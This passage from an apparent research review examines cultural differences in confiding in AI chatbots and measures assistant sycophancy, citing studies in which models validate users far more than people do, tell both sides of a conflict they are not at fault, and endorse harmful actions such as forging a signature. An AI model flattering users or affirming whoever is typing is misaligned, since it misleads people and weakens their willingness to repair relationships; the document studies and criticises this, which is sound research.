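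Folk and colleagues found that anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, statistically explained the cultural differences. This fits less well with the idea that a chatbot appeals to people because it can't judge them or feel burdened, since one would then expect it to appeal most to those who see it as just a machine. The two ideas are compatible if a chatbot can seem human enough to be good company and still have no connection to the user's family. But the participants only imagined the conversations, and people may expect to enjoy a chat without being willing to confide a problem.

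Ratings from real conversations also cast doubt on the anthropomorphism explanation. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes, then rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.29 in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States, and 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil.

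In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied how humanlike the chatbot was. One version had a human name, used emojis and wrote casually, but was not especially warm. This version made Japanese participants less inclined to trust the chatbot, see it as a friend or use it again than the most machine-like version did. Humanlike versions tended to increase trust and engagement among Brazilians.

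These country results are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, and the conversations covered everyday topics such as food. The two teams also asked about different things, Folk and colleagues about technology in general and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues about one chatbot after a short chat. Still, it would be unwise to assume that East Asian users see assistants as more human, or would welcome one designed to seem more human.

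### How often people use AI for support

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. The share who had used AI chatbots for emotional support was 20.2% in France, 20.8% in the Netherlands, 24.6% in Germany, 29.2% in Italy, 31.5% in the United States, 49.0% in Spain and 59.0% in the United Kingdom.

The real differences may be smaller. The samples varied in age, education and social status, and users in the UK sample were much younger and better off than non-users. Each country's sample had between 184 and 200 users, but from 128 to 750 non-users. Even if we take the percentages at face value, country accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether a person had used AI this way, so a threefold difference between France and Britain is compatible with large differences within each country.

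Users also rated their trust in the assistants, the benefits they saw and their inclination to use them. After adjusting for age, religion, social status and other characteristics, Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that country accounted for 6.1% of the remaining variation in trust, 5.0% in inclination to use the assistants and 4.2% in perceived benefits. The other 94–96% was variation between people in the same country that these characteristics had not explained, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that demographics are the main source of variation.

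The survey included no East Asian country, so it can't test either account of the East–West gap. It does show that fear of judgement matters outside East Asia too. Users rated the ability to express feelings without fear of human judgement 4.10 out of 5, close to low cost (4.12) and round-the-clock availability (4.26). So even in countries where researchers usually consider people comfortable asking for help, users like that assistants are not people.

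Global Dialogues, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), covers more of the world. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* combines seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In these surveys, 67% of people reported using AI for emotional support monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. One in five said they would rely on such support even knowing it wasn't "genuine". These rates are far above those of Amat-Lefort and colleagues, probably in part because the surveys reached different people and people differ in what they count as emotional support.

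Regional differences were large on some questions. In CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, agreement on a question about AI's impact on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. But a typical round had about 1,000 participants, or roughly 15 per country, so some regional percentages may be based on very few people.

How often people use an assistant is weak evidence about why they hold back from friends. Two men may both count as weekly users, though one confides in everyone and the other uses an assistant because he can't bring himself to call his brother. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the same people what they tell their friends.

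### What people disclose

Conversation records provide better evidence about disclosure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations, the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM classified each user message as asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something, such as an emotion or a reflection. By early 2026, about a fifth of conversations in each country were mainly expressive.

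That figure is too high. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the classifier had labelled expressive were actually expressive, although it had identified 78% of the expressive conversations. If these rates hold generally, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9% (0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78).

The trend within individuals is more informative. Among 449 users, the expressive share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart. It rose for 81% of users. The increase was 16.2 points in Brazil, 15.7 in India, 10.5 in Nigeria and 9.6 in Pakistan. Any restraint these people began with doesn't seem to have been fixed. They may have learned that more context brings better answers, or newer models may have prompted them to say more, but the records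 aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The researchers also read 100 expressive conversations from each country, and nearly all contained both a disclosure and a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. This is the most direct form of explicit support. It also suggests that someone who would hesitate to say "I'm upset" can tell an assistant a good deal while asking a practical question.

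Of the four countries, only Brazil had self-reflection and emotional conversations among its most common topics, at 5.5% of conversations. People in Brazil also report high relational mobility, which should encourage them to confide in friends. Finding the most emotional use there is therefore some evidence against the idea that machines mainly attract people who can't safely confide in friends. But the Brazilian users were older and more often female than the others, and all the participants were online workers willing to sell their chat histories. The study also included no East Asian country and did not record what participants told their friends.

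Other studies describe the motives that the relationship account assumes but don't test whether those motives explain a cultural gap. *Filipino Students' Willingness to Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) connects willingness to use AI with *hiya*, which it translates as modesty, and with fear of being judged. It argues that a nonhuman listener lowers these barriers. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests that concern for face may lead socially anxious Chinese students to trust chatbots more, but calls this speculation because the researchers did not measure that concern.

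Confiding in a machine can also raise its own worries. In *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026), students hesitated to seek emotional support from AI partly because they feared what might happen to their data, especially data about their visa status. They also feared that the AI would misunderstand their culture. Students with these worries may be safer confiding in a trusted relative.

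People who confide in an AI can still lose face if others find out. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines online posts by people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems. Some posters feared that others would judge them for relying on AI, and some were ashamed of it themselves. Confiding in an assistant therefore removes the burden on a listener more completely than the risk of losing face.

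### What the conversation does for people

People may use assistants often and tell them a lot without feeling much better. Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) tested this directly, though not across cultures. They asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. In two of the experiments, they then randomly assigned each person one of these listeners for a five-minute text conversation, so some people got their choice and others did not.

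Beforehand, people expected the human to be more supportive but also more judgemental. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study. Among people who chose the AI, those who got it felt 0.72 points more empathy from their listener than those who got a human. The AI had no such advantage among people who had wanted a human. An LLM rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

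This matters for interpreting surveys of users. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked about the benefits of AI only among people who had already turned to it, who are the most likely to appreciate it. If more people in one culture choose machines, an average of satisfied users won't help much in predicting what would happen if everyone there had to use one.

The experiments also suggest that people overestimate how harshly others will judge them. Participants assigned to talk to a human rated that person 1.23 points less judgemental afterwards than they had expected. People who always turn to an assistant to avoid being judged may not learn that the risk was small. In a further study of 981 people, four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

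There is less evidence on whether cultures differ in how they react to a machine's replies. In *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria rated simulated conversations between users and chatbots. In some, the chatbot was told to show a companionship behaviour, such as validating the user, claiming to have emotions or calling the user "my darling". Indians and Nigerians generally trusted the chatbots more than Americans did. But companionship behaviours slightly lowered ratings of likability, humanlikeness and trust overall, and this effect did not differ significantly between countries.

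This evidence is too weak to show that people everywhere want much the same from a machine. The average effects were so small that even a large study could miss differences between countries. Raters were also reading someone else's conversation, and a phrase that sounds false to an observer may comfort the person it addresses.

Chatbots instructed to invalidate the user scored lower on all four ratings, but invalidation here included dismissing and trivialising people's feelings as well as disagreeing with them. The result is a reason not to belittle the daughter. It doesn't show that she would mind a gentle question about her father's point of view, or that users in Lagos and London would react the same way to such a question.

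### Can a machine give implicit support?

In all these studies, people describe their experiences or problems in conversation. Implicit support does not require this disclosure, and an assistant can avoid discussing a person's problems. The daughter could spend an hour discussing films with it and feel better, much as she might after an evening of television at her cousin's flat. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that 17.6% of the users they surveyed turned to AI for companionship to ease loneliness.

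But distraction and company are only part of what her cousin gives her. She belongs to his family, he would notice if she stopped coming, and she could ask him for a bed if things got worse. The assistant has no such place in her life. Japanese participants in Tanaka and colleagues' study also favoured a kind of attentiveness that depends on noticing that a friend is low before the friend says so. An assistant can't easily provide this, because it usually has only what the user types to go on.

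Reciprocity is another difficulty. Asian Americans in Wang and Lau's experiment had less stress when support went both ways, but the daughter can't return the assistant's help. This may be a relief, because she owes it nothing. Or the support may comfort her less, because part of the benefit of mutual support is knowing that she matters to the other person. This benefit is easy to miss in the relationship account, which focuses on the burdens that a machine removes.

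Some people may nevertheless feel that they belong with an assistant, and the feeling could comfort them whether or not it is well founded. Explicit claims of a relationship seem a poor way to produce that feeling, since they lowered all four ratings in the experiments by Anthis and colleagues. More modestly, an assistant could remind users of people they already have by inviting them to write about a valued group, as the 2007 stress experiment did. Any comfort would then come from the group, though that experiment gives little reason to expect the reminder to help.

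### Helping people reach one another

Xiao and Calvo (2026) propose in *AI as Relational Translator* that AI should support relationships between people instead of imitating one. Their proposal is aimed at first-generation East Asian migrants in Western countries, who may be far from their families and find that people around them don't recognise their way of showing distress. The system would help to interpret what someone means, for example by checking whether "I'm fine" means that nothing is wrong. It would present a conflict from several points of view, such as a child's wish for independence and a parent's sense of obligation. It would also help people talk to each other, or direct them to friends and community services.

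Such a system might ask the daughter what her father's silence has meant in earlier quarrels and help her write to him. It might also help her ask her cousin for a bed in a way he can easily refuse. This would address relational concern by making the request less of an imposition, whereas a machine that replaces the cousin only avoids the problem. Xiao and Calvo would count the system as successful if people came to rely on it less and had more contact with one another.

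Xiao and Calvo's strongest objection to their own idea is that some ambiguity protects people. Father and daughter may both understand that he will start speaking to her again once she comes to dinner, and that neither will mention the job. A message spelling out her hurt and his disappointment could force them to defend positions they would otherwise have dropped. The system may also misread the silence, or assume from her background that she values family harmony more than she does. Xiao and Calvo therefore want the system to present its interpretations as guesses, ask the user to confirm them, and leave things ambiguous if she prefers.

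The proposal is a concept without user data. An assistant that has only one person's account of a quarrel is also poorly placed to interpret the other person. For a fair test, Xiao and Calvo recommend comparing the system with one that is equally warm but does no cultural interpretation. Otherwise, if people felt better because of the warmth, researchers might wrongly credit the cultural interpretation.

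### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies measured the same cultural gap with both a human listener and a machine. An experiment could do so by asking people in Japan and the United States to write about a real problem for one of three randomly assigned readers: a close friend, an assistant whose conversation stays private, or an assistant whose conversation the friend will read afterwards. Researchers would measure stress and disclosure before any reply arrives, and comfort after it. Before the writing, they would ask participants about their relational concern, how human the assistant seems to them and, as Shi and colleagues did, which listener they would choose.

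Suppose Americans disclose more than Japanese participants by an amount *G*<sub>friend</sub> when writing to a friend, and by *G*<sub>machine</sub> when writing privately to the assistant. The share of the gap that persists is:

*G*<sub>machine</sub> / *G*<sub>friend</sub>

The habit account predicts that the gap will be about as large with a private assistant as with a friend, a ratio near 1, while the relationship account predicts a ratio near 0, or below 0 if the gap reverses. In Schug and colleagues' survey, the gap in willingness to confide in a friend was 0.69 points. If the gap with a private assistant were 0.20 points, about 29% of the original gap would have persisted, and both accounts would be partly right.

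If the gap comes from protecting the friendship, most of it should return when the friend will read the conversation with the assistant, even though the machine is the same. If the gap shrinks whether or not the friend will read the conversation, people in Japan may simply like machines. Adding Mexico, where people report high relational mobility, would show whether the pattern depends on how easily people can change friends or on a broader difference between individualist and collectivist societies.

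The experiment would have to be much larger than the one in 2007. Suppose the gap with a friend is 0.44 standard deviations, as it was for support seeking in Zheng and colleagues' survey of adults. Researchers would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap disappears with a private assistant, and about 650 per group to detect that it halves. They should also repeat the measurements over several weeks, because a habit of keeping quiet might survive the first conversation with a machine but fade by the twentieth.

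## How much today's assistants validate, in which languages, and with what effects

The assistant's manner would affect the result of any such experiment. If the assistant agreed with everything, people of any culture might keep confiding in it because they enjoyed the agreement. The assistant's manner comes largely from training, which turns the choices of many raters into one set of scores.

### How many raters become one assistant

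In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred an answer endorsing the daughter's plan to move out over one that gently questioned it. That figure could hide a sharp disagreement. Suppose half the raters belong to group A, who choose the endorsement 90% of the time, and half to group B, who choose it 30% of the time. The reward model usually receives the message, the two answers and the choice, but nothing about the person who chose, so it can learn only the average, (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. It would learn the same from a single group whose members each chose the endorsement 60% of the time.

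With the strong optimisation of the earlier example (β = 4), the result of training depends on whose choices the developers collect:

| Source of the choices | Raters' choices favouring endorsement | Endorsement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 90% | over 99% |
| Group B only | 30% | 3% |
| Both groups equally | 60% | 84% |
| Four fifths from group A | 78% | 99% |

When the two groups supply equal numbers of raters, people in group B get an assistant that usually endorses the plan, although an assistant trained only on their choices would almost never do so. Recruiting more raters from group A makes the assistant even more agreeable, even if nobody's preferences change. The mix of users has no influence at this stage unless the raters happen to resemble the users.

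*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context. Examples include the rater's identity and the standard a rater applies, which can change from rewarding comfort in one comparison to rewarding accuracy in the next. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines these hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

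Under this rule, the answer most raters prefer can lose. Suppose raters also see a third answer, a blunt "you are being unfair to him". Sixty per cent of them like the endorsement best, then the gentle question, then the blunt answer. The other 40% like the question best and the endorsement least. If every pair comes up equally often, the endorsement wins 60% of its comparisons. The question wins 40% against the endorsement and 100% against the blunt answer, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score. Without the blunt answer, the endorsement would win. An assistant's agreeableness therefore depends partly on which answers developers show raters.

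The paper also gives a way to detect when hidden context may have influenced raters' choices. Developers who use it could at least tell whether raters disagree with each other or just have weak preferences.

### Measuring how assistants save face

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, turned Goffman's idea of face into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. For three of the face-saving behaviours described earlier, an LLM judge marks whether each reply shows the behaviour, and the score is a simple difference:

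share of the model's replies showing it − share of human replies showing it

A score of zero means that the model saves face as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models averaged well above zero:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The judge's labels matched those of human experts in at least 83% of the cases the experts checked, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. But newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were among the models tested. The human figures also come largely from people advising strangers online, and a cousin would probably validate the daughter's feelings more than 22% of the time.

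Another part of the benchmark uses 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases.

The benchmark's most useful test for questions about culture is whether models take the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the writer in every post. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view, then had the models judge both versions. In 48% of pairs, the models told both people that they were not at fault.

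The daughter's father might also tell the assistant his side, in which he had called in a favour, she had thrown it back at him, and he needed some quiet. An assistant that put parental authority first would side with him in both conversations, and one that put independence first would side with her. If an assistant instead tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends on who is typing rather than on a consistent view of families. The 48% may still overstate the problem, because the rewritten stories could leave out damaging details, and a person who heard only the second version might be lenient too.

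Cheng and colleagues also found that datasets of human preferences reward social sycophancy, which is consistent with the lean towards agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. They had mixed success in reducing it with methods that included rewriting the user's message in the third person and further training on less sycophantic answers.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

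*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* appeared in *Science* in March 2026 with slightly different figures from the 2025 preprint. It reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which probably means 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, people affirmed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The paper charts the models' average as a difference of 48 from that baseline, which would put the models at about 87%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely to affirm, which would mean only about 58%.

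The models affirmed the writer of a forum post in 51% of cases where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying about when documents were sent and forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. All lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and their average age was 38. Some imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply, while others discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. In each experiment, chance decided whether the AI affirmed the person's conduct or disapproved of it. The table gives the difference that affirmation made on seven-point scales:

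| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew more than they had told the AI and had presumably already formed a view. Even so, half a point less willingness to apologise or make changes is a considerable effect for one short chat. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

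People still preferred the affirming AI. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

Warm, informal replies and neutral, machine-like ones that gave the same verdict did not reliably differ in their effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain why people became less willing to apologise. For the daughter, whether the assistant ever mentions what her father lost because of the job would matter much more than whether it sounds friendly.

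These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so criticism may have lowered people's confidence as much as affirmation raised it. The researchers had found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. A later experiment provides some evidence that criticism contributed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But blame and perspective-taking differ from believing oneself right, so both results can be true.

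### Effects on other relationships

Ibrahim and colleagues focused mainly on people's other relationships. In one of their studies, people wanted much more emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI, but equal amounts of information from both. In the next, a sycophantic AI made people feel more emotionally supported than a neutral one did, but gave them no more information. It was therefore providing the kind of help they looked for from friends and family.

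In a third study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The effect was small. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic AI would expect more effort than a randomly chosen user of the other AI about 55% of the time. Users of the sycophantic AI also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough.

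The longest study followed 1,364 people, in a sample matched to the US census, for three weeks. Three groups talked every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group used no AI. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they did not spend less time with other people. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically explained about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

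Anat Perry, a psychologist interviewed by Scientific American, argues that people learn to get along through the friction of advice they don't enjoy. The three-week study supports part of this concern, since a person who finds human company less rewarding may seek less of that friction. But it found no difference in intellectual humility between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

All this evidence comes from the United States, and results could differ where people worry more about burdening others. The daughter already expects a call to her cousin to be awkward. If an assistant makes her feel understood at once, the call may seem even harder, and she may never make it. But if she has never relied on talking things through with her relatives, feeling understood so quickly by an assistant may not make their company any less satisfying.

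Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A reward model fitted to such choices, without data on who made them, would represent the preferences of the other 45.4% as a weaker liking for the sycophantic style.

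### Comfort without agreement

The benchmark's measure of validation includes replies such as "You're right to feel this way", so a high score may partly reflect kindness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Conversational receptiveness means showing understanding of another person's view while remaining willing to disagree with it, as in "I can see why his silence hurts, but I think 'never listens' is unfair to him."

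Isley and colleagues had an LLM write more receptive versions of human comments that told forum users they were in the wrong. The new versions kept the same verdict 98% of the time but scored much higher than the originals on measures of social sycophancy, including three from *ELEPHANT*. Among replies that found the user at fault, whether written by people or models, sycophancy scores correlated strongly with receptiveness (0.64).

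The earlier gap between 72% and 22% for validation could therefore be largely good manners. This objection applies less to the test with both sides of a conflict, which counts verdicts, and to the *Science* figures, which count replies that affirm what the user did.

People also preferred receptive criticism. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same critical verdict. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen. For replies originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points. Forum comments are often harsh, so they had more room for improvement. Participants were judging advice to somebody else, and people may appreciate such criticism less when it is about them.

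Telling a model to be more receptive can also make it more deferential. Isley and colleagues avoided this by first anchoring the model to its own judgement and then having it write receptively. The order matters because a model that starts by looking for common ground may end up adopting the user's conclusion.

The scale that Rehani and colleagues developed avoids some of the confusion. Its eight items cover behaviour such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, questioned assumptions or flattered excessively, and none covers whether it acknowledged feelings. Of the three parts of sycophancy, readers tended to see excitement favourably and obsequiousness unfavourably, while their reaction to uncritical agreement was mixed. A developer could therefore satisfy users by removing the obvious flattery while leaving the uncritical agreement in place.

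In more recent work, Chi and colleagues found that each soothing behaviour appeared in 80–93% of GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts and each reframing behaviour in 68–85%, but each form of endorsement in only 19–40%. Their method differs from that of *ELEPHANT*, so the figures can't show whether models have improved. They do show that a model can comfort nearly everyone while endorsing only a minority.

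Simply telling GPT-5.6 that it was the writer's close friend increased endorsement and reduced reframing, whereas telling it that it was a licensed therapist did the opposite. Both instructions increased soothing. Lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful, so their ratings would give developers little reason to prefer either.

Posts that vented also received more soothing than posts that sought advice, by 0.58 standard deviations, and more endorsement, by 0.31. The difference in endorsement fell to 0.23 after Chi and colleagues accounted for topic, length, negative emotion and whether the post described a conflict. So if people in one culture tend to present their troubles as practical questions, they may get less comfort and agreement from the same assistant, even if it has no information about their culture. They might also be the people who most need comfort. The posts were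 all from Reddit, so this is a guess about other cultures.

### More agreement in some languages than in others

A user's language can also affect how agreeable a model is. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six fairly small open models in 38 languages. They gave each model an opinion and two prewritten replies, one that agreed and one that refused or disagreed, and measured which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

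Every model favoured agreement more often in languages that are almost absent from its training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-covered ones such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M. It was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones. With Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral topics.

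The results suggest that models agree more in some languages because they had little training data in them, not because they learned that Khmer speakers, for example, prefer agreement. The well-covered languages belong to very different cultures, including Latin American ones with high relational mobility and Middle Eastern ones with low mobility. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which were trained for particular groups of languages, showed almost no extra agreement in the middle group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, but failed badly in languages they had barely encountered. Agreement also increased where a model had to split words into more tokens, which is unrelated to what speakers want.

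Some of the sycophancy the test measured may be incompetence in the language. A reply that agrees may repeat more of the user's words, and a model that is poor at a language may assign repeated words a higher probability. Either way, a Khmer speaker with a false belief would be less likely to be corrected. The test measured agreement with opinions, so it is weak evidence of how well the models comfort people.

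The differences are subtler in better-covered languages. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, three times each. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205. One prompt contained an ambiguous reference, which Claude refused to resolve in all three German runs, while in the Spanish runs it chose a meaning without saying so. Baluta relates this to German speakers' preference for explicitness. That may be right, but three runs of one prompt are thin evidence.

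When people needed emotional support, the length of Claude's replies and how it referred them to institutions varied by language. Otherwise, Baluta found that the replies mostly followed culturally neutral templates and seldom reflected how people live where each language is spoken. Baluta was the only expert to assess the replies, and all six languages are European.

The closest evidence for Japanese is about when to validate. *I Understand How You Feel* tested whether models could decide if the next reply in a conversation should validate the speaker. On 200 utterances, half labelled as calling for validation, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered yes about 96% of the time in English and 97% in Japanese. Native speakers were more selective. The model therefore did not usefully distinguish between moments or between cultures. Part of the Japanese material was machine-translated from English,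 so even a perfect score would not prove that a model can identify when Japanese people want comfort.

### Models and cultural norms of emotion

An assistant could still adapt well if it had learned how people in different cultures express emotion and only needed a prompt to use that knowledge. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans from an earlier study. The participants had rated how strongly they would express different emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings than European Americans to "engaging" emotions, which tie people together, such as friendliness and guilt. They gave lower ratings to "disengaging" emotions, which set a person apart, such as pride and anger.

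The researchers then asked each model to answer as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, 190 times per question. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for every nationality, which was accurate for Latin Americans but not for European Americans. European Americans are well represented in the training data, so a lack of data can't easily explain the error. Perhaps training had made the models so friendly that their imitations of people were friendly too, but the study did not test this.

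When answering as Latin Americans, all six models matched the human results better overall in English than in Spanish, the language the original participants had used. A Mexican user who writes in Spanish may therefore get a less accurate picture of Mexican emotional norms than one who writes in English.

The models also mostly repeated one typical response for each nationality, whereas real Mexicans and Americans differ widely among themselves. An assistant that relied on these typical responses would treat every Mexican user as the average Mexican. But the models were role-playing, and a model that imitates Mexicans badly might still give a Mexican user good support.

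A difference between replies counts as cultural adaptation only if it reflects what helps the people who receive them, and none of these studies shows that. Language is also a poor guide to culture, since people in Madrid and Mexico City both write in Spanish, and many people in India write to assistants in English.

### Do collectivist settings encourage sycophancy?

In the theoretical paper *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) suggest that collectivist settings encourage AI sycophancy as a sign of loyalty and social affirmation. They argue that people in individualist settings care more about authenticity, which prompts models to be less ingratiating.

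The two studies Du and colleagues cite for the collectivist half of this claim are not about AI. One examines officials who profess loyalty to an autocrat, and the other examines how the ways Saudi employees try to influence their supervisors affect the employees' performance ratings. In both, the flatterer wants something from a more powerful person. Du and colleagues point out that an AI has no rank and no interests of its own, and that usually nobody else is watching. An assistant's flattery therefore can't signal loyalty, which is one reason a supervisor may value flattery from an employee.

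The conjecture also combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that users in collectivist societies like sycophantic replies more, and the second is that models give them more such replies. The second would require the users' preferences to influence the model through their messages, their ratings or the developers' decisions. The Korea Times (2025) reported that leading Chinese and American models were both highly sycophantic in the tests by Cheng's team. That is some evidence against a large effect of the developer's country, but the questions came mostly from an English-speaking public, so the tests don't show how the models treat Chinese users.

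Research on human support doesn't clearly favour the conjecture either. In Tanaka and colleagues' study, Japanese participants cared less than Americans about raising a friend's self-esteem, and in Heine's experiments, Japanese participants persisted more after failure than after success. Both findings suggest less desire for praise. But people who want to avoid losing face might be especially grateful for an assistant that never contradicts them. Latin America, which is collectivist but high in relational mobility, might differ from East Asia in either direction.

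No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people in several cultures to sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies and compared the effects. Cheng's team warn that their results probably reflect American norms and may not hold elsewhere. The four-country study by Anthis and colleagues comes closest, but its participants only rated other people's simulated conversations.

A better experiment would have people discuss a conflict of their own and would vary comfort and endorsement separately. Each reply would either endorse the participant's side or ask about the other person's, with or without comfort. If Japanese and American participants differed only in how they responded to comfort, developers could adapt an assistant's warmth without changing its verdicts. If they differed in how they responded to the question, the choice would be harder, because the reply that people in one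 country liked best might also make them least willing to apologise.

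## Can one level of agreeableness be right for everyone?

Without such an experiment, developers have to choose an assistant's manner before they know how people in different cultures would respond to it. The simplest option is to set a single target for how much the assistant validates and challenges all users in a given kind of situation. How much this harms users depends on how much the best level varies from person to person, and on how much of that variation lies between countries.

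### A simple model of the cost

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that each person in a quarrel like the daughter's has a best level of validation, and that the loss from a reply grows with the square of its distance from that level. A reply that misses by two points then does four times as much damage as one that misses by one. If *b* is a person's best level and *t* is the assistant's target, the average loss is:

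average of (*t* − *b*)² = variance of *b* + (*t* − average of *b*)²

The developer can change only the last term, which is zero when the target equals the average best level. The average is therefore the best single target, and the loss that remains is the variance of people's best levels.

If the developer instead sets each country's target at that country's average, only the variance within countries remains in the loss. The share of loss removed therefore equals the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation between people that lies between countries. Milfont and colleagues report an ICC of 0.09 for ratings of relational mobility in 39 countries. If the best levels of validation varied in the same way, country targets would remove 9% of the loss.

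Information about the individual could remove more. If a signal has a correlation of *r* with people's best levels, a developer who uses it to predict those levels removes *r*² of the loss:

| What the developer uses to set the target | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a single target) | 0% |
| Country, with an ICC of 0.09 | 9% |
| An individual signal with a correlation of 0.3 | 9% |
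| An individual signal with a correlation of 0.5 | 25% |
| Country and an unrelated individual signal with a correlation of 0.5 | 34% |

Knowing a user's country is thus worth as much as a fairly weak clue about the user herself.

A small average gain can still be large for some countries. If the total variance is 1, the variance within countries is 0.91 and the standard deviation between country averages is 0.3. A country two standard deviations from the overall average is then 0.6 away from it. Under the single target, its people's average loss is 0.91 + 0.6² = 1.27, about 40% more than the 0.91 under their own target. If country averages follow a bell curve, about one country in 20 is at least that far from the overall average. For a country one standard deviation away, the extra loss is about 10%.

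Even in the more unusual country, the single target would suit many people better than a country target. If best levels there also follow a bell curve, about 38% of its people have a best level closer to the overall average than to their own country's average. Across all countries, switching to country targets would make roughly 45% of people worse off, although the average loss would fall.

All these results depend on an ICC for ratings of how freely people think those around them can change relationships. Nobody has measured what level of validation is best for each person, and country could account for much more or much less of the variation in that. Some of the variation in ratings within countries comes from careless answers. If such noise made up a quarter of all the variation in the ratings, country would account for 12% of the rest.

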